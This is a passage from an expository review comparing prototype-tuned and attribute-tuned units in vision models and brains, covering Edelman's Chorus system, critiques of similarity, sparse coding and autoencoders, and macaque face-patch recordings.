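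The ten-number code did not always beat the 200 measurements. Under the original labels, it lost one of the three comparisons and tied another. With the nearest training views as the readout, the system misplaced 8 per cent of the views of new quadrupeds but half of those of new aircraft. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar put its overall accuracy, about 80 per cent, at 10 to 15 points below that of people in comparable conditions. Duvdevani-Bar and Edelman (1997) found an error rate of 17 per cent on 20 new objects in a smaller test of the same design, reported in *Representing familiar and novel objects by similarities to reference shapes*.

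### What the short code discards

The ten-number code did worse at telling new objects apart. For the same 43 objects, the system confused one with another in 15 per cent of views, against 7 per cent with the 200 measurements. For 20 objects picked at random, which differed more from one another, the error rates were 5 per cent with the code and 1 per cent with the measurements. The code still placed these 20 objects sensibly, although none had served as a reference object. For example, it represented a giraffe mainly by its similarity to the cow, the cat and the *Tyrannosaurus*.

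The system computes the ten numbers from the 200 measurements, so they contain no information that the measurements lack. Any improvement in categorisation must therefore come from discarding or reducing differences that the readout would otherwise have to ignore. A buffalo and an ox differ in many of the 200 measurements, but most of these differences are irrelevant to whether each is a quadruped. Two animals that resemble the cow and the cat to about the same degree end up close together in the ten-number code. This makes it easier for the system to classify both as quadrupeds but harder to tell them apart.

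The experiment shows that similarities to a few whole objects can support the categorisation of new ones, without a stage that extracts parts or named properties. It leaves open whether prototypes are a better way of discarding detail than attributes. The 200 measurements were untrained descriptions of brightness, whereas the modules had learned from examples to ignore viewpoint and to separate ten objects. Ten units trained on the same images to detect legs, wings or an upright posture might have improved categorisation as much, or more. A fair comparison would give both codes the same number of units and training images, and test them on the same new objects.

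### How many modules should respond

Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar did not aim for a very sparse code. Each module responded most strongly to its own object, but its responses to other objects were rarely very weak. They saw this as an advantage because it kept several modules active for most inputs, and they considered a winner-take-all scheme incompatible with the idea behind Chorus. If three of the ten modules respond appreciably to an image, the activity ratio is 30 per cent, which is closer to a dense code than to a local one.

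A larger system could be much sparser. Edelman suggested that the brain might have several hundred groups of cells tuned to reference objects, with three or four groups active at a time. If three out of 300 groups were active, the activity ratio would be 1 per cent and there would be about 4.5 million possible combinations, even ignoring differences in response strength. The 1997 experiments used too few modules to test whether categorisation would work as well in such a code.

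Edelman and Shahbazi describe another way to make the code sparse, by recording only which modules' activity exceeds a threshold. Similar inputs tend to activate the same modules, so the system can use the resulting pattern as a memory address to find records of similar past inputs. Computer scientists call this locality-sensitive hashing. However, the threshold removes the graded differences that the landmark method relies on, so the code needs more modules to make up for the lost precision.

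Making the modules more selective would not be simple either. In the 1997 system, the tuna and fly modules responded to most of the randomly chosen new objects, so their outputs were nearly useless for telling those objects apart. Edelman and Shahbazi acknowledge that radial-basis units are poor at rejecting false positives and suggest strong inhibition as a possible remedy.

### Evidence from human judgements

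Some support for Chorus comes from experiments on people. Florin Cutzu and Edelman generated animal-like shapes from numerical parameters, choosing the values so that the shapes formed a planned pattern, such as a cross, in parameter space. They asked people to judge how similar the shapes were or to match them from memory, and used the answers to compute a map in which shapes that people found similar, or confused, lay close together. The map closely reproduced the planned pattern. It matched the pattern consistently less well when they shifted the animals' parts to a common centre, which turned the animals into meaningless star-like objects.

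A Chorus-type model reproduced the pattern for the intact animals. This shows that people preserve the similarity relations among such shapes, as Chorus requires. But as Edelman recognised, any code that changes smoothly with the shape can preserve them, including a code with one direction-tuned unit for each parameter.

### Similar in what respect?

A red cherry resembles a red bus in colour and a green grape in shape. Critics of similarity as an explanation, including the philosopher Nelson Goodman, have argued that saying "a is similar to b" means little until someone says in what respect. Földiák applied this argument to Chorus in a commentary published with Edelman's article. If similarity is closeness in a space, and a red cherry is close to a red bus, which is close to a green bus, then the cherry can't be very far from the green bus, even though they share neither colour nor shape.

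The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1977 that people derive similarity from features. In Tversky's contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where A and B are the sets of features of the two objects, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise similarity, and features that only one of the objects has lower it. In 1993 Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner argued that the act of comparison itself helps to determine which respects count. On either account, a prototype unit's response may depend on features that the system has to represent first.

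Chorus also depends on features of a kind, since every module computes its output from 200 measurements of an image. Each measurement describes the brightness of one patch, which is far from the abstract properties that an attribute unit would signal. The objection therefore shows that similarity depends on some features, but not that the system must represent "striped" before it can respond to zebras.

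It leaves the problem of choosing between respects. Edelman and Shahbazi reply that a system can learn from the consequences of its actions which differences matter. An animal that treats two berries as alike because of their colour, and falls ill, can give colour less weight in future. Edelman had earlier proposed a formula for the similarity of an object A to an object B that allows for such learning:

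s(A, B) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(A) pᵢ(B) sal(pᵢ, B)

Here pᵢ is the output of module i, the weight wᵢ depends on the context, and sal(pᵢ, B) reflects how useful that module is for distinguishing B from other objects. Because sal(pᵢ, B) depends on B but not on A, the similarity of A to B can differ from that of B to A, as it often does in people's judgements.

The weights in this formula apply to whole prototypes, though, and similarity may matter in only one respect, such as colour. No weight on a "red bus" unit can make it ignore the shape of a bus. The system could instead compare its "red bus" and "green bus" units, which differ only in colour, but a little noise would hide the difference between their responses to an object shaped very unlike a bus. Take Gaussian units of the kind defined earlier, with σ = 1, and suppose that red and green are one unit of distance apart and that the shapes of a cherry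 and a bus are three apart. A red bus produces responses of 1 and 0.61, a difference of 0.39. A red cherry produces responses of 0.011 and 0.007. The ratio between the two responses is the same for both objects, so the information about colour survives, but the difference is about 90 times smaller for the cherry.

Stretching a module's tuning until it is sensitive only to colour would solve this, but the local tuning would be all that remained of the prototype. Földiák allowed that such changes could help but pointed out that they make the units less like prototypes and more like features. Edelman accepted the technique as standard.

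In reply to the commentaries, Edelman also argued that abstract features are a poor starting point for generalisation. Knowing that something is red reveals very little about it, while knowing that it resembles a cherry reveals a good deal. Children of about two also tend to take a new word as a name for an object of a certain shape before they take it as a name for a colour or a part. However, the cherry argument compares a single attribute with a whole object, and a list such as "red, round, small and shiny" would narrow the possibilities much further. The evidence from children is more relevant to the dispute, but it concerns the order in which people learn words and does not show which units they use to see.

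Things can be alike in ways that aren't visible. The words "rage" and "RAGE" look quite different, yet readers treat them as the same word, and David Andresen and Chad Marsolek asked in their commentary how Chorus could group them. Edelman proposed a learned association between two separate prototypes. Similarity of shape doesn't help in such cases, so the strengths of Chorus don't extend to properties that depend on meaning or use.

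### The pet fish problem

Philosophers and psychologists have long objected that prototypes don't combine the way concepts do. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith gave a well-known version of the argument in 1981. They considered a rule from fuzzy logic in which something's score as an example of "A and B" is the lower of its scores for A and for B. A guppy is a rather untypical pet and an untypical fish. If it scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish, the rule gives it 0.4 as a pet fish, but most people consider it an excellent example of one.

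In 1996, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore concluded more generally that concepts can't be prototypes. People can understand endless new combinations of concepts, which suggests that they work out the meaning of each combination from the meanings of its parts. But the prototype of a pet fish doesn't follow from the prototypes of a pet and of a fish.

They argue against a theory of what concepts are, but a code for perception has a more modest task. To represent a guppy in view, the system only has to compare it with the reference objects, and it need not derive the result from "pet" and "fish". Edelman replied in a similar way to an earlier version of Fodor's argument. A system with modules for a tuna, a cow and a car can represent many other shapes by their graded similarities to those three, so it is not limited to three visual concepts.

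The reply is much weaker when the system has only a description, such as Földiák's example of a pink submarine. An attribute code can combine its unit for "pink" with its units for a submarine. A prototype code can't just average its responses to a flamingo and a submarine, because the average would include the flamingo's shape as well as its colour. The system would first have to work out which differences among its prototypes correspond to pinkness, the same conversion that zero-shot recognition requires. The pet fish problem is therefore a disadvantage of prototype units when a system has to build a new category from words, but it is no reason to reject them for seeing.

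Földiák raised a related problem about visible objects. Edelman had suggested that an animal resembling both a camel and a leopard could be a giraffe. Földiák asked how the system would know that it was a hoofed animal with spots and not a predator with a hump. Edelman replied that someone seeing such an animal for the first time couldn't tell whether it was about to graze or hunt, and would have to learn from what it did. That is true of its behaviour, but a first-time viewer could still see whether it had spots or a hump.

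The landmark method gives a better answer. One coordinate can stand for the body (0 for hoofed, 1 for predator) and another for the marking (0 for a hump, 1 for spots). The camel is then at (0, 0) and the leopard at (1, 1). A spotted hoofed animal at (0, 1) and a humped predator at (1, 0) are both at a distance of 1 from each landmark, so these two prototypes can't separate them. Adding a third, such as a spotted deer at (0, 1), does. Földiák's example shows that the code needs enough landmarks in the right places, which ten randomly chosen reference objects may not provide.

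### Parts and their arrangement

Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar wrote that the most severe limitations of their system were that it could not cope with objects that moved across the image, changed size or partly hid one another, and that it did not explicitly represent structure. Similarity between whole objects can miss small changes that matter. For example, Nathan Intrator noted in another commentary that a telephone that is off the hook has nearly the same overall shape as one that is on it.

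Goldstone's commentary gives a numerical example of the benefit of representing parts. If every object consists of five parts chosen from a stock of 15, and any two parts can stand in one of eight relations, Goldstone calculates that storing each possible object whole would take (15 × 8)⁵ representations, or about 25 billion, while a code for parts and relations would need only 23 elements. Like the 2ⁿ count for attribute units, this is an argument against having one unit for every object, but it is a weaker argument against Chorus, which can represent objects that have no unit of their own. The number of landmarks must still grow with the number of ways in which objects vary independently, and objects made of interchangeable parts vary in many ways.

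As a solution, Edelman proposed applying the same method to fragments. Each module would come in several versions, one responding to its preferred shape just above where the eye is looking, another just below, and so on. The pattern of activity would show which shapes were present and roughly where.

Edelman and Shahbazi extended this approach to scenes. Their system represents a scene with two objects as 30 numbers. Ten measure how similar one object is to each of ten shape prototypes, ten do the same for the other object, and ten compare the arrangement of the two with a set of standard arrangements, such as one patch directly above another. The system stores each scene twice, once with each object as the point of reference, so that either object can be used to retrieve the whole scene.

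In tests on simple scenes, moving one object by 10 to 50 pixels changed the code gradually, in line with earlier results from people. Swapping the two objects changed the code more than moving both together did, which matches a finding from brain imaging. These tests measured how far apart two scenes were in the code but did not require the system to answer questions about structure. The parts were also easy to find, since each scene consisted of two separate objects on a black background.

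The extension changes what some of the units represent. A unit that responds most strongly when one thing is directly above another responds in the same way to a cup on a table and a bird on a roof. It is locally tuned, like a prototype unit, but it represents a relation shared by many kinds of scenes. To represent structure, Edelman and Shahbazi kept graded similarity but dropped the requirement that every unit compare its input with a whole object.

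## The view that sparseness and geometry decide the kind of unit

A third view holds that whether a system learns units for abstract features or units for similarity to prototypes depends on how many units may be active at once and on how its inputs are arranged in representation space. On this view, neither kind of unit is right in general, so mixtures such as Edelman and Shahbazi's units for spatial relations should be common.

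### When distance and projection agree

The link between the two kinds of unit is the formula for squared distance:

‖x − p‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖p‖² − 2p·x

Ranking inputs by their closeness to p gives the same order as ranking them by their projection onto p if all inputs have the same length, but the orders can differ if the lengths vary.

A readout that compares one input with many prototypes doesn't need the inputs to have equal lengths. The term ‖x‖² is the same for all of them, whatever its value, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest value of

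p·x − ‖p‖²/2

This is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, or bias, so a nearest-prototype readout is always linear. The bias matters when the prototypes differ in length. For example, the input (1.2, 0) is nearer to a prototype at (1, 0) than to one at (3, 0), but its dot products with them are 1.2 and 3.6, so the second prototype scores higher. Adding the biases of −0.5 and −4.5 changes the scores to 0.7 and −0.9, and the first prototype then scores higher.

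The boundary between two prototypes is therefore flat and lies halfway between them. Conversely, any flat boundary lies halfway between some point and its mirror image, so every linear readout for two categories is equivalent to comparing the input with two prototypes. These prototypes needn't resemble any member of either category, so a linear readout that separates horses from zebras is no evidence that the system stores a typical horse.

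An attribute unit, max(0, w·x − b), also behaves differently when all inputs have the same length. If w and all inputs have length 1, w·x is the cosine of the angle between them. With b = 0, the unit is active for half of all directions. With b = 0.87, it is active only within about 30 degrees of w, which in three dimensions is about 7 per cent of the sphere. Its activity peaks at w and falls off on every side. The unit is therefore locally tuned among the inputs it receives, although it is tuned to direction in the full space. Raising the threshold b makes it sparser and more local.

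### From one active unit to several

Olshausen and Field's procedure becomes k-means clustering if its penalty on activity is replaced with a rule that exactly one unit is active, with an activity of 1. The reconstruction error for an input x is then ‖x − φₖ‖², where φₖ is the active unit's basis function, so the best unit is the one whose basis function is nearest to x. The best basis function for a group of inputs that share a unit is their average. K-means alternates between assigning inputs to the nearest unit and averaging the inputs in each group. *Fast approximations to structured sparse coding and applications to object classification* (2012) describes k-means as sparse coding with a single nonzero coefficient that must equal 1. The units of this code are prototypes in the ordinary sense, the averages of the inputs they represent.

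The fixed strength is essential. If the single active unit can take any activity, the code is just as sparse, but its units are tuned to direction. When each φ has length 1, the best activity is φ·x and the remaining error is ‖x‖² − (φ·x)², so the winner is the unit with the largest absolute projection. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) explains that learning then moves each unit to the direction that best fits its group of inputs (their leading singular vector) instead of to their average.

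A small example shows what happens when several units may be active. Suppose one part of an image is the point (1, 0) and another is (0, 1). The data contain each part alone and the two together, at (1, 1). A code with two units can do the following.

| Limit on the code | Best pair of basis functions | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One active unit, strength fixed at 1 | (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) | 0.50 |
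| One active unit, any strength | (0.85, 0.53) and (0, 1) | 0.38 |
| Two active units, any strength | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |

(Swapping the two parts gives equally good solutions in the first two rows.) With one active unit, one basis function has to be a compromise between a single part and the combination. With two active units, each can represent one part and contribute to several combinations. Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, found the same contrast in images of faces. Clustering produced whole faces, whereas non-negative matrix factorization, whose units can add to one another but never subtract, produced parts of faces.

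Most sparse codes lie between these extremes. *SplInterp* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders as a generalisation of k-means. Each set of active features defines a region of representation space, and within that region the reconstruction is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The set of active features therefore works like a cluster label, and their strengths show where in the region the input lies. There can be as many regions as there are possible sets of active features, usually far more than there are features.

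### The price of ten attributes

The value of shared parts depends partly on how many units a code needs and how many are active at once. Suppose animals differ in ten independent yes/no attributes, each true of half of them. An attribute code needs ten units, with five active on average. A winner-take-all code with one prototype unit for each combination needs 1,024 units, but only one is active at a time. Other codes fall in between, such as one that divides the attributes into two groups of five and gives each of the 32 combinations within a group its own unit.

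| Attributes combined in each unit | Units | Active for each animal | Activity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 on average | 50% |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 5 | 64 | 2 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% |

Suppose each unit uses 1 unit of energy for maintenance and an extra amount e whenever it is active. The attribute code then uses 10 + 5e per animal, the 64-unit code 64 + 2e and the prototype code 1,024 + e. Of the four codes in the table, the attribute code uses the least energy when e is below 18, and the prototype code uses the least when e is above 960. Between those values, the 64-unit code uses the least, although its units represent neither single attributes nor whole animals.

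Units that combine attributes can also make a code more reliable. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) found that populations of such units led to far fewer decoding errors than populations without them, even with the same number of spikes. But a randomly connected network would need many more neurons than the minimum to cover all combinations of nearly all the attributes, though Johnston and colleagues point out that learning rules at work in the cortex could reduce this problem.

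The statistics of the data can change the comparison. If each attribute applied to only one animal in ten, the attribute code would have one active unit on average, as few as the prototype code, with about a hundredth of the units. But under a strict limit of one active unit, it still could not represent the 26 per cent of animals with two or more of the attributes. If only a dozen of the 1,024 combinations ever occurred, twelve prototypes would be enough, and the attribute code would be barely smaller.

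### Covering a continuous space

Many inputs vary continuously rather than forming clusters. The direction an animal faces, for example, can be any angle around a circle. Place cells in the rat's hippocampus respond to this kind of variation, and each is active when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. Sengupta, Tepper and colleagues (2018) showed in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks* why a network might learn such units without being instructed to.

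Their networks try to give similar inputs similar outputs. In its basic form, the goal is to choose an output yₜ for every input xₜ so as to minimise

Σ (xₜ·xₛ − α − yₜ·yₛ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs and α is a similarity threshold. If outputs may be negative and α is zero, the best solution projects the data onto the few directions in which they vary most. Neurons, however, can't fire at negative rates. When no output can be negative, the product yₜ·yₛ can't fall below zero, and it equals zero only if no unit is active for both inputs. The network therefore tends to give overlapping sets of active units to pairs whose similarity exceeds α, and separate sets to all other pairs. Each unit ends up responding to one neighbourhood, and together the units tile the space.

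For inputs on a circle or a sphere, Sengupta and colleagues solved a simplified version of the problem with pencil and paper. On a sphere, a unit centred on x₀ responds as

A max(0, x₀·x − cos ψ)

where A sets the height of the response and ψ is the angle at which it reaches zero. This has the same form as an attribute unit with threshold cos ψ, but on the sphere it is locally tuned. An input outside the sphere would reveal its direction tuning. With ψ = 60 degrees, the unit's response to an input at x₀ is 0.5A, and doubling the length of that input raises the response to 1.5A.

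Simulations produced the same kind of tiling on less regular data. Sengupta and colleagues trained a network on 100 views of a teapot, each a list of 23,028 pixel values, and its units came to cover different ranges of viewing angle. On handwritten zeros, units covered different slants and degrees of elongation. These units are tuned like prototype units, but each represents a range of continuous variation instead of a category. When the researchers gradually concentrated points on a circle into four clusters, the tiling changed smoothly into hard clustering. The same objective can therefore produce overlapping tiles or separate prototypes, depending on the density of the data.

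*Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) describes tiling as soft clustering, in which an input can belong partly to several clusters. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) reports a newer network that learns from one input at a time. This network also tiles rings, including unevenly sampled ones, and more irregular shapes.

Whether a non-negative code has to tile also depends on how many units can be active at once. On a circle of radius 1, four non-negative units pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly if two can be active together. If only one can be active, the units have to spread around the circle, and reconstructing every point to within 0.1 takes 32 of them.

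Bhalla and colleagues tested how the limit on the number of active features affects sparse autoencoders. They placed circles, spheres, helices and five other kinds of shape in a 128-dimensional space and formed each input by adding points from a few of the shapes. When about four features could be active at once, a small, fixed group of features tended to reconstruct each shape. With a lower limit, each shape was split among features that also represented unrelated shapes, and with a much higher one, many redundant features were active for each point. In autoencoders trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which allowed between 64 and 256 active features, curved concepts were spread over many more features than their geometry required. The best limit in the synthetic data depended on how the researchers had built the inputs, so it can't be used as a general limit for language models.

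### Discrimination and generalisation

Sparseness also affects how much learning about one input carries over to another. In 2013 Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi described a trade-off in which sparser activity helps a network tell inputs apart, while denser activity helps it treat different versions of an input alike. The trade-off arises from the overlap between the sets of units that different inputs activate.

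Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, modelled a large layer of units of the form max(0, w·x − θ), with random weights and a shared threshold θ. Raising θ makes activity sparser. When all inputs have the same length and the weights are Gaussian, the share of one input's active units that also respond to a second input depends only on the activity ratio and the cosine of the angle between the inputs.

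| Activity ratio | Unrelated inputs (cosine 0) | Moderately similar (cosine 0.5) | Nearly identical (cosine 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 78% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 67% |

Reducing activity from 50 to 1 per cent cuts the overlap between moderately similar inputs by about four-fifths, but cuts the overlap between nearly identical inputs by only about a quarter. A readout can then respond differently to moderately similar inputs while still recognising a slightly noisy version of a familiar one.

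Xie and colleagues found that the best activity ratio depends on the task. In one set of simulations, the network had to learn arbitrary yes/no labels for random patterns and then recognise noisy versions of them. It performed best with fewer than 10 per cent of the units active, regardless of the number of patterns, the noise and the number of input dimensions. In another set, it had to learn an output that varied smoothly with the input, as in movement control. The more slowly the output varied, the denser the best code became, especially with few training examples. Broadly overlapping codes are useful in such tasks because neighbouring inputs need nearly the same output.

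The insect brain seems to represent smells with a code of intermediate sparseness. A fruit fly has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, the neurons that store its odour associations, and 5 to 10 per cent of them respond to any one odour. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers the alternative of one cell per odour. The fly could then represent only about 2,000 odours, and would miss an odour whenever its cell failed to respond. It also could not use the similarity between related mixtures. In a model of the locust's olfactory system, *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* finds that the firing threshold sets a surprisingly sharp boundary. Input patterns that differ by less than a certain amount become more alike in the Kenyon cells, and those that differ by more become more distinct.

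For storage alone, extreme sparseness can still be best. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* models memories that link an input pattern to an output pattern, and its network stores the most memories when each output pattern has only one active unit. The paper also gives reasons for the brain to avoid this extreme, including weaker generalisation and vulnerability to damage.

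All of this concerns how broadly a unit is tuned and doesn't settle what the unit represents. The units in Xie and colleagues' model point in random directions, so a high threshold makes them locally tuned but doesn't centre them on zebras or any other category.

### When networks learn units for one class

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) counted how many units in small networks came to represent a single class. Each input was a string of 500 bits from one of ten classes. All members of a class shared the same block of 50 ones, and the other 450 bits were partly random. The network had one hidden layer, and in the standard version it had to output a 50-bit pattern assigned to the input's class. A hidden unit counted as selective if its activity was higher for every member of one class than for any input from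 another class, or lower for every member.

Usually between 0 and 10 per cent of the hidden units were selective. More were selective when the network had fewer training examples and when the random part of the input contained fewer 1s. Selective units became rarer when the researchers switched off random bits in the shared blocks, and almost disappeared once about 40 per cent of each block was missing. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, raised the average number of selective units from 18 to 21 at 50 per cent dropout and to 74 at 90 per cent. Gale and colleagues suggest that several duplicate units for a class may protect the network against this kind of noise.

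The researchers had avoided giving each class its own output unit in case this encouraged selective units in the hidden layer, but when they tried it, very few selective units appeared.

The findings fit the view that the arrangement of the data affects what units represent, but they aren't evidence for prototype units as a whole. Each class had its own block, so a unit that detected only that block would also be selective for the class. The hidden units took weighted sums of their inputs, which made them direction-tuned, so they resemble a unit that detects stripes in a world where only zebras have them.

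An experiment with words shows how a different task can produce units that represent parts shared by several words. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, trained a network with 200 hidden units to repeat words made of three parts, each a letter or letter pair. Ten beginnings, ten middles and ten endings gave 1,000 possible words. The network learned either 30 or 300 of them, and either repeated words one at a time or held lists of up to nine in memory.

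Only the network trained on lists from the larger vocabulary developed units for individual letters. By a lenient criterion, it had 33 such units, covering 23 of the 30 letters and letter pairs. One unit was highly active for every word containing K, including words absent from its training, and almost inactive for all other words. This network could also repeat lists of new words, while the one trained on lists from 30 words almost completely failed to do so.

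Bowers and colleagues attribute the difference to the problem of keeping several items active at once. If each word is a pattern spread over many units, adding the patterns of several words produces a blend that could also have come from other words. The network can still pick out the most likely words from a vocabulary of 30, but this no longer works with 300, and separate letter units remove the ambiguity.

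Deleting a unit that was active for a particular letter made the network fail on an average of 25 per cent of the words with that letter, and on almost none of the others. So the units contributed to recall, though the network could often recall a word without one of them. They weren't always necessary for generalisation, because a network that learned the 300 words one at a time could repeat every new word presented alone, without any letter units. The letters were also already separate units in the input and output, so the network only had to preserve them through the hidden layer, not discover them.

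### Three tests for a unit

Tests that distinguish the two kinds of unit have to use inputs that distance and projection rank differently.

One test for local tuning is to exaggerate the preferred input by moving from the average of all inputs to the proposed prototype and beyond, as a caricature does with a face. A direction-tuned unit may level off at its maximum, so only a fall in activity indicates local tuning, and the exaggeration has to go far enough to reveal it. Suppose the average input is at (0, 0), a typical zebra is at (1, 0), and a Gaussian unit with σ = 1 has its peak at (2, 0). The unit's response rises from 0.61 for the typical zebra to 1 for one exaggerated twofold, which looks like direction tuning. The response doesn't drop back to 0.61 until the exaggeration is threefold, at (3, 0).

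Another test is to keep the proposed attribute constant and vary everything else. A "striped" unit should respond equally to equally bold stripes on a small or large animal, in any posture. A zebra prototype unit should respond less as the animal becomes less like a zebra. Changing one property at a time may miss this decline. If 25 properties each shift by 0.4, the response of a Gaussian unit with σ = 1 drops to 0.14, but a single shift only lowers it to 0.92. The opposite error, mistaking a feature unit for a prototype unit, can occur when a network rescales its inputs to equal length. Adding an irrelevant property to (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling. The response of a unit that projects onto the first coordinate then falls by 29 per cent, even though the unit gives the second coordinate no weight.

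The remaining test recombines parts from different categories, for example by putting a zebra's coat on a car. A "striped" unit should respond as strongly to the striped car as to a zebra, while a prototype unit's response should depend on how much of the zebra is left. Suppose that replacing the coat moves the input by 1 and replacing the body moves it by 2 in a perpendicular direction. With σ = 1, a Gaussian prototype unit's response is 0.61 without the coat, 0.14 without the body and 0.08 without either. The last figure is the product of the other two because the squared distances add and the Gaussian turns sums into products. In a direction-tuned unit above its threshold, the effects of the two changes add instead. This difference can distinguish a zebra prototype unit from a score like that of Avidan and colleagues, which also represents a single category but grows along a direction.

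| Unit | Exaggerate the preferred input | Vary other properties | Put the preferred part in another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Striped", direction-tuned | Grows or levels off | No change | Full response |
| Projection onto the average leopard | Grows or levels off | No change if the variation is at right angles to the average | Partial response, with effects that add |
| "Moderate temperature", locally tuned | Falls | No change | Full response |
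| Zebra prototype, locally tuned | Falls | Falls | Partial response, with effects that multiply |

The exaggeration test mainly shows the form of a unit's tuning, and the recombination test mainly shows its content, so neither can replace the other. Bowers and colleagues' letter units pass a version of the recombination test, since the K unit responded to K in new words. Exaggeration would be harder to test in that experiment because each letter was either present or absent.

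Researchers can avoid such limits in an artificial network by setting its internal activity directly to any point they choose. But if no real input could produce that point, training may not have shaped the unit's response there, so a fall in its activity would be weak evidence that it stores a prototype.

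## What neurons in monkey and human brains respond to

Faces are the best-studied case, partly because researchers can describe them with a manageable set of numbers. Macaque monkeys also have several small areas of cortex, called face patches, whose neurons respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. In a code for faces, each individual corresponds to "zebra" in the animal example, and a shared property such as a wide face corresponds to "striped".

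### A space of faces

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, built a representation space from 200 frontal photographs of human faces. They marked 58 landmarks on each face by hand and used their positions to describe its shape. They then warped each photograph to move its landmarks to the average positions, and used the result to describe the face's "appearance", such as its colouring, separately from its shape. Principal component analysis reduced each of the two descriptions to 25 numbers, so every face became a point in a 50-dimensional space with the average face at the origin. Most dimensions affect several parts of the face together. The first shape dimension, for example, changes the hairline, face width and eye height.

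Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 new faces by drawing coordinates at random and showed two monkeys each face three to five times. They recorded 205 neurons, 106 in the middle face patches and 99 in the anterior medial patch (AM), which earlier work had identified as the last stage of face processing in this part of the brain. For each neuron, they averaged the faces, weighting each face by how strongly the neuron responded to it. The line from the average face to this weighted average is the neuron's preferred axis.

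Activity rose steadily from one end of this axis to the other. The axes of neurons in the middle patches mostly followed shape, while those of AM neurons mostly followed appearance. But as with the exaggerated zebra, a unit tuned to one stored face, or exemplar, near the end of the range tested could also produce this steady rise.

### Axis or exemplar

Moving a face at right angles to the preferred axis should weaken the response of an exemplar unit but not of an axis unit. Chang and Tsao found that AM neurons had almost flat tuning in these directions, while simulated exemplar units with the same sparseness and noise had clear bell-shaped tuning curves. The neurons' tuning was also flatter than that of simulated units whose exemplars lay twice as far from the average face as real faces do, and of simulated units whose tuning was stretched by a factor of up to eight in some directions.

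In a more direct test, Chang and Tsao identified a neuron's preferred axis during the recording and immediately generated 144 faces that varied along that axis and one perpendicular direction. Across 22 neurons, tuning in the perpendicular direction was on average 8.5 per cent as strong as tuning along the preferred axis, so faces that looked very different could produce nearly the same response.

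They also compared how well the axis and exemplar models predicted responses to new faces. For each face x, the axis model computed w·x, and the exemplar model computed the distance ‖x − p‖ from a fitted exemplar p. Each model then passed its result through a fitted cubic curve. The researchers fitted both models to the responses of 32 neurons to 1,900 faces and tested them on the other 100 faces. The table also includes two alternative descriptions of the faces and the limit that noise in the neurons' responses placed on prediction.

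| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Projection onto an axis, in the shape and appearance space | 56.9% |
| Distance from an exemplar, in the same space | 41.7% |
| Linear combination of units from a face-recognition network | 30.2% |
| Projection onto an axis, in a space built from raw pixel values | 29.9% |
| Noise ceiling | 71.1% |

The axis model fit clearly better than the exemplar model in the shape and appearance space, but an axis model in pixel space fit worse than either. The choice of space affected the fit at least as much as the choice between the two models. An experimenter who tests for local and direction tuning in an unsuitable space could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

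The two models' predictions also become more similar as the exemplar gets farther from the average face. The typical distance of a real face from the average can serve as one unit. If an exemplar is L units from the average, moving the average face one unit towards it shortens the distance between them by 1. Moving the face one unit sideways lengthens the distance by √(L² + 1) − L, which is 0.41 for L = 1, 0.24 for L = 2 and 0.05 for L = 10. An exemplar unit with L = 10 would be hard to tell from an axis unit, but nobody has a face that far from the average, so the unit would not store a remembered individual in any useful sense.

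Some AM neurons respond to only a few of the faces they are tested with, whichever way the head is turned, and researchers had thought they detected particular individuals. Chang and Tsao found that these neurons, too, had nearly flat tuning at right angles to their axes. Their activity rose sharply towards one end of the axis and was low elsewhere, much like that of an attribute unit with a high threshold. Such a neuron may respond to several people who look nothing alike because their faces all lie far along its axis but differ in directions that barely affect its activity.

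Chang and Tsao's simulations suggest why a brain might use axes for faces. They trained a simple network to identify 200 faces from the activity of 200 units. Units that measured distance from a face worked better when the face space had few dimensions, but units that measured position along an axis did about as well once it had more than six. With only ten units, the axis units were better above three dimensions. They also coped better with noise. These results fit the view that the best kind of unit depends on how the inputs are arranged, and they give no reason to expect axes where inputs vary in only two or three ways.

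### What an axis stands for

Every face has some position along a neuron's preferred axis, so the axis represents content that faces share. But the average neuron was tuned to about six of the 50 dimensions, and most of these dimensions combine several parts of the face. The result is strong evidence that neurons are tuned to directions, but weaker evidence that each neuron signals a distinct property.

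*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) describes an experiment that swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between realistic images of different monkeys. Neurons in AM and a neighbouring patch responded mainly to individual local features and showed little preference for particular combinations. A neuron that prefers a certain pair of eyes should therefore respond to them on another monkey's face, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it compares the whole face with one stored individual.

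Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, dispute the claim that it "cracked the code" for recognising individuals. They point out that researchers had long proposed that populations of neurons represent faces, and call the idea of one neuron for one face a "straw man". This is a fair objection to how the result was received, but it is weaker against the comparison of models, because the exemplar units there responded to many faces in a graded way.

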